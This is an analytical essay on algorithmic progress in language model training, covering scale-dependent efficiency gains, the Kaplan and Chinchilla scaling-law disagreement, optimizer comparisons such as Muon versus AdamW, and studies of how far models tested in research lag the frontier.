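When f(C) rises, the measured speed of progress depends on the older design used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains one model a year, raising the compute 4.2-fold each time but always using the same recipe, a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts layers. Assume that the first model is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM and that mixture-of-experts layers give a constant twofold gain. An ordinary dense transformer would then need twice the compute to match each model.

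| Year | Compute, relative to the first model | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 1,630 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2,660 | 2 |
| 3 | 74 | 4,330 | 2 |
| 4 | 311 | 7,060 | 2 |

Efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to dense transformers. Both figures are correct, although the developer has invented nothing since the first year. The growing number in the third column reflects how poorly an LSTM would perform with 311 times the compute, and no developer is going to train such a model.

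A rate measured against an old design is therefore a poor guide both to how much next year's methods will improve on this year's and to how little compute someone now needs to reproduce an old, small model. In these experiments, the transformer cuts the compute needed to reach one target 29-fold but only 7.9-fold for an easier target, so a single number no longer describes both the access effect and the performance effect.

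Even "against recurrent networks" is too vague a description of a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues chose a plain LSTM because it was available in 2012, which makes sense for a history that starts then. But in experiments described in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a newer recurrent design reached a lower loss than transformers for the same compute. Relative to that design, the transformer would show no gain. Evidently, not all recurrent networks scale as weakly as the old LSTM.

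### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiment used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The reconstruction extends the result to a run 65,000 times larger, and extrapolating that far turns a small error in a fitted exponent into a large error in the gain. The total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year, depending on the exponent for the LSTM. An error of roughly a tenth in that exponent would produce that whole range. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold falls within it, so the experiments can't show that their estimate is too high.

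Imperfect tuning could produce such an error. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for transformers, until later work found that small batches and the right settings nearly closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer using SGD with batch sizes above 128. They concede that a thorough search at every scale might find better settings for LSTMs too. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) offers some support for this. In its tests, a simplified LSTM did best with a much smaller batch than a GPT-style transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues list the same batch size, 64 sequences, for both designs. However, their sequences were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTM, since transformers benefit more from long contexts.

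Earlier experiments by other groups had mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Droppo and Elibol on speech, in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. They also cite work by Bansal and colleagues on translation, which found little difference in how the designs they compared improved with more data. The first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper compared its extrapolated 91-fold advantage in 2017 with a 60-fold figure credited to Ho and colleagues. That figure is Hernandez and Brown's result for translation, which Ho and colleagues only quote.

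Their own estimate of the transformer's gain is about 7 and barely depends on scale, rising from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. Their method would probably give a low estimate whether or not Gundlach and colleagues are right about a gain in the hundreds. The formula lowers every transformer's loss by the same percentage and has a separate trend for the date, so a transformer advantage that grew with the size of the run would mostly be counted in the date trend.

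They also tested only part of the training recipe, with no experiments on data, and their constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers may be too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two scaling studies that found larger gains over dense models: 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The studies disagree widely about the size of the advantage, but both found that it grows with compute. If that is right, the zero growth against dense transformers in the example above is too low.

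A reader's comment on the forum post *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* suggests that many comparisons understate this gain because they give mixture-of-experts and dense models the same number of tokens per active parameter. The commenter reads a published set of experiments as showing that a model using one-eighth of its experts' parameters for each token achieves a threefold saving, but only if it gets three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model. When the model uses one thirty-second of its experts' parameters, both factors rise to six.

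Some gains may shrink with scale instead. Forethought also cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering the training text helps at small compute budgets, but that with enough compute any filtering does harm. The researchers behind the 2026 experiment on recipes and datasets expected a less extreme decline. If they are right, extrapolating the 12-fold gain from newer data in their small runs could be as misleading as treating the transformer's 7.9-fold gain as its advantage at the frontier.

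There is even less evidence for post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with checkable answers probably works better in larger models, partly because a model that almost never solves a problem has hardly any successes to learn from. But nobody has measured how that gain varies with compute.

The runs show that the advantage of transformers over one kind of LSTM grows with scale, so a constant proportional saving looks like a bad assumption for that change. The size of the advantage at the frontier is still a guess, within a factor of ten either way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an economic analysis, overstates this evidence by treating the bias toward large scales as conclusively established.

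### Small laboratories and early tests

If the largest gains appear only in large runs, better methods have helped rich developers more than poor ones. In the first version of their work, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that a developer whose compute kept pace with the frontier gained 21,400-fold in efficiency over an LSTM from 2017 to 2025. Forethought puts the gain at only 155-fold for a developer whose compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. At these rates, the compute needed for the same performance halved about every 7 months for the first developer and every 13 months for the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer.

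Gundlach and colleagues originally gave a much lower figure of 20-fold for progress at 10^18 FLOP. They concluded that small developers had gained less from algorithms than from hardware, which improves 32-fold in ten years if it doubles every two. With a 155-fold gain from algorithms, that conclusion no longer holds. Part of the disagreement may come from whether 10^18 FLOP refers to the old design's compute or the new one's, which matters a lot when the gain rises steeply with compute.

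Small laboratories can also gain by training on better data, which helped more than newer model recipes did in the 2026 experiment, or by distilling a larger model. They are at the greatest disadvantage when they want to develop a new architecture and show that it works.

Such a laboratory may test an important method and see little benefit. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They sorted inventions into those they expected to help at any scale and those they expected to need a lot of compute, then tested both kinds in a small model. The first kind improved the model, while the second had no effect or made it slightly worse. All the compute-dependent inventions they analysed change the attention mechanism, but they could not say exactly why some inventions depend on compute and others do not. The transformer is a weaker example. Ho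 and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales, but the transformer's gain of nearly eightfold in a tiny run is hard to overlook.

Small tests seem best suited to confirming methods that should work at any scale, and a poor result on one is weak grounds for rejecting a method if there is reason to think it needs a large run. It is hard to know which kind of method one has before paying for the large run. A cheaper first step is to train at several small sizes and compare how quickly each method improves with size. This would have shown the transformer's growing advantage in the runs of Gundlach and colleagues, but it might miss a method that helps only above the largest size tested.

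Forethought expects researchers to need less skill to recognise better methods as budgets grow, because once a method's advantage reaches a hundredfold or more, even a clumsy implementation beats a carefully tuned older design. This could be true of another invention like the transformer. But the reconstruction contains only two changes whose gains depend strongly on scale, and one reader of the forum post points out that two cases are weak evidence of how a third would behave.

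## How findings about training methods are overturned

Extrapolation from small runs led to the best-known mistake in this field. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Many did, until Hoffmann and colleagues showed in March 2022 that a smaller model trained on more text did better. Other findings about training have failed less completely. Some were broadly right but had the wrong numbers, and others stayed true but became less relevant as developers' aims changed. Some reported gains shrank once researchers tuned the older method as carefully as the new one.

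### Advice to build larger models

Both studies asked how to divide a compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D to get the lowest loss. Both described the best model size with a power law:

N ∝ C^a

Since C is about 6ND, the number of tokens then grows as C^(1−a). Kaplan and colleagues estimated a at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The two rules diverge quickly as compute grows. The last column of the table assumes that a developer starts with 20 tokens per parameter.

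| Rule | Parameters, for 100 times the compute | Tokens, for 100 times the compute | Tokens per parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29× | 3.5× | 2.4 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10× | 10× | 20 |

Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of the period, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla, the smaller model, did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. The new rule may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of text. DeepMind also had only these two large runs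 to compare.

The refitted scaling law can be used to estimate how much compute the older advice wasted. A balanced model with about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion training tokens would have matched Gopher's predicted loss with half the compute. The waste grows with the compute budget. Under the same law, a developer who starts with a balanced model and follows the 2020 rule uses about 1.4 times the necessary compute after a hundredfold increase in budget, and nearly four times after a ten-thousandfold increase.

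Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale. One formula implied that the most efficient use of compute, C, required data to grow only as C^0.26, while another implied that data had to grow as C^0.54 to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text. They expected their laws to break down at or before 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That limit seemed remote because their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters. But four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which used more than a third of that compute, and Gopher later used two-thirds of it.

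### Why the small runs misled

Later work confirmed that the newer rule gives better models, but the reason for the disagreement remained unclear. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed it to the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 experiments lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, regardless of model size, and measured the loss along the way. At early measurements the rate was still high, so the loss was worse than in a run whose schedule ended at that point.

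Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result in a newer setup, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then corrected its possible faults one by one. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text. Each row keeps the corrections above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

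| Setup | Exponent a | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer included in the count | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned settings, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Leaving it out understates size and compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Because the error shrinks as models get larger, the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

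Warmup is the opening stretch of a run, when the learning rate rises gradually. In the 2020 setup it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens, which is more than some small models should train on in total. At low compute budgets, models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. This favoured very small models, which can process more tokens for the same compute, and again made the best model size seem to grow too fast with compute. Porian and colleagues fixed this by setting the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters in the model.

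The remaining gap came from the optimizer's settings. With half a million tokens in every batch, small models took only a few hundred training steps. After tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size, Porian and colleagues got an exponent of almost exactly 0.5 without any learning-rate decay. Matching the decay to each run had changed the exponent by only 0.03. DeepMind's rule was therefore right, but its researchers had misidentified the cause of the earlier mistake. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still repeats their explanation that the error came from extrapolating from the early part of training runs.

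Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached part of the same answer with hardly any training. They asked what exponent the 2020 study would have found if DeepMind's law were exactly true. That study did not count embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors. In DeepMind's models, the total is roughly

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

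where N now excludes the embeddings. If N is one million, embeddings make up 83% of the total. If N is one billion, they make up less than 5%. Pearce and Song simulated models in the 2020 size range, left out the embeddings and got an exponent of 0.78 with the refitted constants, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters. Changing only how they counted parameters moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74.

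Parameter counting alone can thus explain the published exponent of 0.73. But that figure already included a correction for batch size, and the uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Porian and colleagues can account for both figures, so their explanation is more complete. They concede that their runs were much smaller than DeepMind's, and the effects of all the faults they identified shrink as models grow. A laboratory with enough compute for larger test runs might never have made the mistake. The correction took 26 months, and the explanation took more than four years.

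### The right balance, with the wrong constants

DeepMind's correction also contained an error, the faulty fit that implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the fit's confidence interval for the exponent a was implausibly narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

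One of the original study's lead authors later traced the problem to the fitting program, which had stopped far too early. The program searches for constants that reduce the total error and stops when further changes hardly help. DeepMind's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement look tiny. The paper made the problem worse by rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which overstates the data penalty by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

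The mistake hardly changed the main advice because it affected only one of the three methods. The other two did not depend on the fitted formula, and both supported a ratio near 20. For Gopher's compute, the faulty formula suggested a model of 40 billion parameters. Under the refitted law, choosing that size instead of Chinchilla's 70 billion would have wasted only about an eighth of the compute.

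*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found another discrepancy, of up to 15.2%, between the sizes DeepMind published for its 50 models and the sizes a standard formula gives for their layers and widths. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes were used.

They then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see what would break the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number to every size did more harm, making the best ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model. This helps explain why DeepMind's result held up despite its counting problem and the 2020 study's did not. DeepMind's discrepancy was a similar percentage for most models, while the 2020 study had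 left out a part that mattered much more in small ones.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less secure than the rule that parameters and tokens should grow together. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reanalyses DeepMind's results and gets exponents of 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens. But the best ratio is about 36 when the exponents in its formula come from theory. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in one of DeepMind's other methods, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and uses the parabola's lowest point as the best model size.

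The best ratio of tokens to parameters can also change with the model and the text. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports a best ratio of only 3.5 to 4.9 for networks whose units communicate in pulses. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that better text favours fewer tokens per parameter. But Porian and colleagues found that the best numbers of parameters and tokens grew almost equally on one of the datasets DeepSeek used, and they suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text. Another group found that its models needed more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla and credited improvements in model design. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got a result close to DeepMind's.

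### Training small models for longer

The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers also pay to run the finished model. Its lifetime compute is approximately

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the finished model reads and writes. If T is large enough, a smaller model that needs more training is cheaper overall.

Under the refitted law, a model with 35 billion parameters would reach Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but it would use 70 billion fewer operations per token once deployed. These savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use.

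*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) included these running costs in the scaling law. It recommended smaller models, trained for longer, for developers who expect around a billion requests. Across the paper's 47 models, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But a law fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit of more text at extreme ratios, so the calculation for the 35-billion-parameter model would be unreliable at, say, a hundred times its ratio.

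Developers have moved a long way in this direction. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, had about 1,900 training tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Meta was solving a different problem, so this does not refute DeepMind's result. Kaplan and colleagues had already written in 2020 that hardware limits usually led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was most efficient. DeepMind's researchers also pointed out that Chinchilla would need less compute to run than Gopher.

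The older law is still useful for estimating how much extra training compute a smaller model will take, and later formulas for long training runs and scarce text build on it. But the habit of treating 20 tokens per parameter as the right amount for every model went out of date.

### Gains that depend on the comparison

Optimizers are especially hard to compare. Researchers usually claim that a new optimizer reaches the same loss as Adam in fewer steps. That result depends on how well they tuned Adam, and they have more reason to find good settings for their own optimizer than for Adam. Adam's lead over plain gradient descent shrank once researchers tuned gradient descent properly.

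Porian and colleagues showed how much an ordinary baseline can be improved. Adam uses gradients to update a model's parameters. It keeps a running average of the squared gradients, and a setting called β2 controls how far back that average reaches. They found that the common value of 0.95 worked poorly with small batches, and that 0.99 or 0.999 worked better. At low compute budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each reduced the loss by up to 0.5, which is a very large gain. At the highest budgets, these changes hardly helped.

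A new optimizer tested in small models against an untuned baseline could therefore get credit for a gain that better settings would have produced. Its advantage would tend to fade in larger runs, where the settings matter less. In the same experiments, learning-rate decay instead became more useful as compute grew.

Researchers can also pick the wrong method by stopping a comparison early. In DeepMind's tests, AdamW did not overtake Adam until about 80% of the way through training, but it finished clearly ahead.

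### Muon in 2026

Muon has come closer than earlier optimizers to displacing Adam. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the claim that Muon reaches the same loss as Adam in about half as many steps, and lists DeepSeek-V4 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5 among the large models trained with it. Its adoption by several companies is good evidence that it works at scale, but weaker evidence for the size of the gain, because measuring that would require training the same large model with each optimizer.

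Muon sped up training 1.26-fold in the NanoGPT contest, well short of the doubling commonly claimed for it. However, the contest measures training time, while the claim is about the number of training steps. A result from one small model also can't establish whether the claim holds for large ones.

Some users of Muon are cautious. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, calls the evidence from large-scale use "anecdotal". Its developers adopted Muon after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the size of the gradient varied much less from step to step than with AdamW alone. Steadier training can prevent failed runs, but it does not show how much compute an optimizer saves.

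Muon also replaces AdamW only in part. Developers use it for the large weight matrices inside attention and feed-forward layers, and keep AdamW for embeddings, normalization and usually the output layer. A training run labelled "Muon" therefore still depends on well-chosen AdamW settings.

Newer experiments are designed to compare optimizers more fairly. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) compares AdamW, Muon and four variants of Muon with the same model, data, training budget and learning-rate schedule. This removes several sources of bias, but the shared schedule may still suit some optimizers better than others. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tunes the learning rate separately for each combination of optimizer, model size and amount of text. Its models have 30 million to 600 million parameters and are trained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter.

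According to the paper's title, the gap between the optimizers after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) reverses as the amount of pretraining data grows. A single speedup figure for Muon therefore would not cover both short and long pretraining, and a comparison at 20 tokens per parameter might mislead a developer who plans to train a small model for much longer and then fine-tune it.

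### What has lasted

The transformer, Adam-type optimizers and the power-law form of scaling laws have outlasted many claims about how best to use them. Researchers still apply the formula from DeepMind's 2022 study to new designs. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), for example, fits it separately to several models that reuse some of their layers. The predicted losses can be compared directly across these models, but the fitted constants cannot, because a reused parameter contributes more than one used only once.

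Porian and colleagues tested the power-law form by predicting the loss of a run larger than those used for the fit. They trained a 901-million-parameter model with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and its loss was in line with the predicted trend. The fitted curve extrapolated well only when they had tuned the settings at every size. When a scaling law fails to predict a larger run, the cause may therefore be poorly tuned small runs rather than a change in how models scale.

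The formula did need one important change, the addition of a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not reach zero, but they left the floor out because they saw no sign of it in their data. Pearce and Song show that this omission, together with the way of counting parameters, helps explain another disagreement, over how fast the loss falls with compute (C). In the 2020 study the loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in DeepMind's the loss above its floor falls as C^(−0.178).

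Another finding from 2020, that a model's shape matters much less than its size, has held up reasonably well. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. But lowering the loss by a few percent can take a lot of compute, so a developer planning a large run still has good reason to choose the shape carefully.

The durable findings mostly concern which quantities matter and how the loss changes as they grow. Exact numbers are less durable because they depend on how researchers count parameters, which text they use and how well they tune each run. The rule of growing parameters and tokens together has survived because different methods, reanalyses of the same data and new experiments on other text gave similar exponents. DeepMind also checked the rule with a large model before publishing. The exponent from 2020 came from one setup, and its main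 faults all biased the estimate in the same direction.

Popularity also helps a method last. Transformers and Adam may have lasted partly because engineers have spent years adapting the rest of the training recipe to them, while rivals seldom get the same attention. Influential results are also more likely to be corrected. Several groups rechecked the Chinchilla law because developers were using it to plan expensive runs, but a claim that nobody builds on can be just as wrong and never be corrected.

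## How long tested models stay current in research

The 2020 advice on model size lasted 26 months before Hoffmann and colleagues overturned it, but a few famous cases can't show how long findings about training usually last. That requires a half-life, the time after which half of a set of findings no longer holds or no longer applies. To measure one, a researcher needs a sample of findings chosen without regard to how long they lasted, and a fixed rule for deciding when a finding has failed. The researcher must also use survival analysis to account for findings that have not failed yet.

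Suppose 10 of 100 findings fail in their first year. Of the 90 that survive, 40 are only a year old, so the researcher can follow just 50 through a second year, and 10 of those fail. Survival analysis multiplies the survival rates of the two years, 0.9 × 0.8, to estimate that 72% of findings last two years. Counting 20 failures among 100 findings would give 80%, which is too high because it treats the 40 newer findings as having lasted two years. The half-life is the age at which the running product of yearly survival rates falls to 50%.

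### A half-life from medicine

Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, applied this method to 100 systematic reviews of medical treatments. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question and usually pools their results. The reviews dated from 1995 to 2005 and typically covered 13 studies.

A review needed updating if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result, or changed the effect size by at least 50%. It also needed updating if new evidence changed the view of how well the treatment worked, revealed a harm, or added a caveat that would affect doctors' decisions. To keep these judgments consistent, the team compared each review's wording with that of newer analyses, guidelines, textbooks and "pivotal" trials. Shojania (2007) defined a pivotal trial as one at least three times the size of the largest earlier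 trial, or one published in any of five leading medical journals.

The median review went 5.5 years before needing an update (95% interval 4.6 to 7.6). But 23% needed updating within two years of publication, and 7% were already out of date when they appeared. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others. Publication delay accounted for many of the early updates. While 15% of reviews needed updating within a year of publication, only 4% did within a year of the end of their literature search.

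A review that needs updating may still be right. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* covers reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews. Of the 204 that had a pooled main result and were updated by mid-2017, only eight changed their conclusion. This is partly because only 60 of the updates added new trials to that result, but even if all eight changes were among those 60, the share would be only 13%. A review's half-life also depends on its field. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years in fields with a high rate of publication.

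The same method would work for findings about training, but the answer would depend heavily on what counts as failure. For example, developers no longer follow the figure of 20 tokens per parameter, but it largely holds up as a way to get close to the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Two recent studies measure how long researchers keep using a model and how far the models they test are behind the best ones available, both of which are easier to count.

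### When use of a model peaks

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked the use of 62 language models across 108,514 papers that cite them. Many papers mention a model only as background, so Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the sentences around each citation, and identified 22,504 papers that used the cited model in their research. The classifier had a false positive rate of 6% but missed about 42% of the sentences that described use. Trišović argues that these misses lower the counts without changing how use rises and falls, which is true if the miss rate is the same every year.

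Let u(t) be the number of papers that use a model at age t. The two measures are

time to peak = the age t at which u(t) is highest

lifespan = t2 − t1, where u(t) stays at or above half its peak from t1 to t2

Both are relative to the model's own peak, so a specialist model with few users can have as long a lifespan as GPT-4. To smooth out the yearly counts, Trišović scaled each model's use to a maximum of 1 and fitted a curve:

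u(t) = c0 + c1 × t + c2 × t²

If c2 is negative, a model's use rises, peaks at −c1/(2 × c2), and then falls. For the 2023 models as a group, c1 is 1.38 and c2 is −0.45, so use peaks at about 1.5 years.

| Release year | Models in the fit | Age at peak use (years) | Years of data | Peak age as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 13 | 4.0 | 7 | 57% |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | 6 | 57% |
| 2021 | 6 | 2.9 | 5 | 58% |
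| 2022 | 14 | 2.0 | 4 | 50% |
| 2023 | 19 | 1.5 | 3 | 50% |

Trišović also fitted a separate curve to each model and found a clear rise and fall for 57 of them. With each later release year, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter. At that rate, a model released four years after another would have a lifespan about 35% as long. Release year predicted both measures far better than a model's size, architecture or openness did.

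### The problem of short records

A model released in 2023 had at most three years of data by the end of 2025, so a peak at four years could not yet appear. In every group, the fitted peak comes halfway or slightly more than halfway through the available data, as the last column of the table shows. The available data shrinks from seven years for 2019 models to three for 2023 models, or by 19% a year. If the fit always put the peak halfway through the data, time to peak would seem to shrink by 19% a year even if the true time to peak had not changed.

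Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising and repeated the analysis with only older models. The yearly reduction in time to peak fell from 27% to 24% when models had to be at least three years old, and to 18% when they had to be at least four. She argues that an effect caused by short records would have fallen toward zero. But even among the oldest groups, the length of the records still shrinks by roughly 16% a year, close to the remaining 18% reduction in time to peak.

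Comparing models at the same age, which the fitted curves allow, is a better test. Use of the 2019 models rose by about a fifth of its eventual peak between their second and third calendar years, while use of the 2023 models fell by about two-fifths of its peak over the same ages. Short records can hide a later revival, but they can't produce a fall of that size. Papers missing from the February 2026 database snapshot could have exaggerated the fall, since the third year of the 2023 models was 2025, but the newer models probably lost users sooner.

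It is less clear that each generation will age faster than the last. All five peaks, calculated by adding peak age to release year, fall between early 2023 and mid-2024. Researchers may have abandoned old and new models at about the same time, when ChatGPT and its rivals changed what researchers expected a model to do. A single change like this would produce the same table as a steady acceleration, but it would not imply that later models will have even shorter lifespans. The sample contains no model released after 2023, so applying the 27% rate to current models would be a guess.

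Citation counts also don't capture all use of a model. People may stop citing a model once it becomes a standard part of other software, which would shorten the measured lifespan of older models in particular. Even when few people still use an open-weight model, anyone who keeps a copy can repeat an old experiment years later. If the provider of a closed model changes or withdraws it, nobody can check earlier results that depended on it.

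### How far tested models are behind the frontier

Some models are already out of date when a researcher tests them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a large index of scholarly papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that tested language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They then compared each paper's best model with the best one publicly available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined benchmark score:

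gap = ECI of the best available model − ECI of the best model tested

Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap between the tested model and the frontier for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 15 points a year. At that rate, the median paper tested a model about eight months behind the frontier. Gringras and Salahshoor use a slower rate of 12.5 points a year, which puts the lag at ten months.

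The result depends heavily on when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assume that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. A paper published on 1 July gets an assumed test date in early January. If the tests actually took place the previous July, they are comparing the model with rivals that did not exist at the time, and their estimate of the gap is too large.

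| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Months at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 8 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 3 |
| No assumption: 746 papers with stated dates | 3.52 | 3 |

The 180-day estimate is probably too short, because it approximates only the time from submission to publication, and researchers run their tests and write the paper before they submit it. Assuming a full year instead gives nearly the same gap as the papers with stated dates, so a year may be more accurate. In that case, researchers typically tested models only about three months behind the frontier, and most of the aging happened while they wrote the paper and waited for publication.

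However, the papers that state test dates may not be typical. Test dates appear in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers, and the median gap varies by field, from about 3 points in scientific reasoning to nearly 13 in education. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore warn against attributing the difference between these medians to publication delay.

### Is the gap growing?

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the gap between frontier models and the models in published tests grew by 4.07 points a year. The rate depends on the assumed test dates, but it was at least 1.83 points a year under every assumption they tried. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the tested models improved about two-thirds as fast.

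The gap in points can grow even if the delay does not, because when progress at the frontier speeds up, a model eight months behind is more points behind than before. Gringras and Salahshoor mention a separate study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues that avoids this problem by measuring time directly. Among 11,628 records on language models in medicine, the time from the release of the newest model named in a study to the study's publication also grew. The two studies used different papers and measures, so together they make a growing delay more likely, though neither replicates the other.

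Part of the gap comes from papers on very old models. In 983 papers from 2025 and 2026, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, and the median gap was 29 points, or about two years. But most of these papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the analysis counts as GPT-3.5 from June 2023, although ChatGPT ran newer models by 2025. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned a model according to the date, the median gap across all papers fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points.

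Researchers also choose cheaper models when stronger ones are available. In 4,014 papers, the same developer had released a stronger model in the same family within 90 days of the one tested, and the median difference was 12.63 points. That median depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose recorded dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and using that date widens the gap to 91 days, which excludes those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

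### Results about one model, conclusions about "AI"

Results from an old model are less confusing if the reader knows which model was tested. But Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, instead of the models tested. They classified the abstracts with a DeepSeek model and corrected its results using 231 papers that two people had also labelled. Using only one person's labels gives 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person, so about half is a fair summary. The odds of a general conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

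Even a reader who checks the methods section may not learn whether a model's reasoning mode was on. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models state this, and only 2.2% of abstracts do.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, which includes the test date, access to tools, the wording of prompts and the number of runs. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three items: the exact model version, the kind of AI the conclusion is about (such as the best available or a cheaper version), and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that this would add about two sentences to a typical paper.

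The test date is not one of those three items, although missing test dates are the main reason the median gap could be either eight months or three. A separate specification for the checklist requires both the test date and the model version, and Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the two lists conflict. Requiring the date would add almost no work for researchers and would make the next audit much more reliable.

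### Which results outlast the model

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because it came from a model behind the frontier. They didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so they can't tell which conclusions would change. They did test the common suspicion that papers with negative conclusions about AI rely on older models than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of this overall. The difference was −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to 0.20).

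According to the Axios article *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, an Oxford University study found that chatbots often gave people wrong health advice, mostly because of how the users asked their questions. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, objected that the researchers had tested only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time of the article, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.2.

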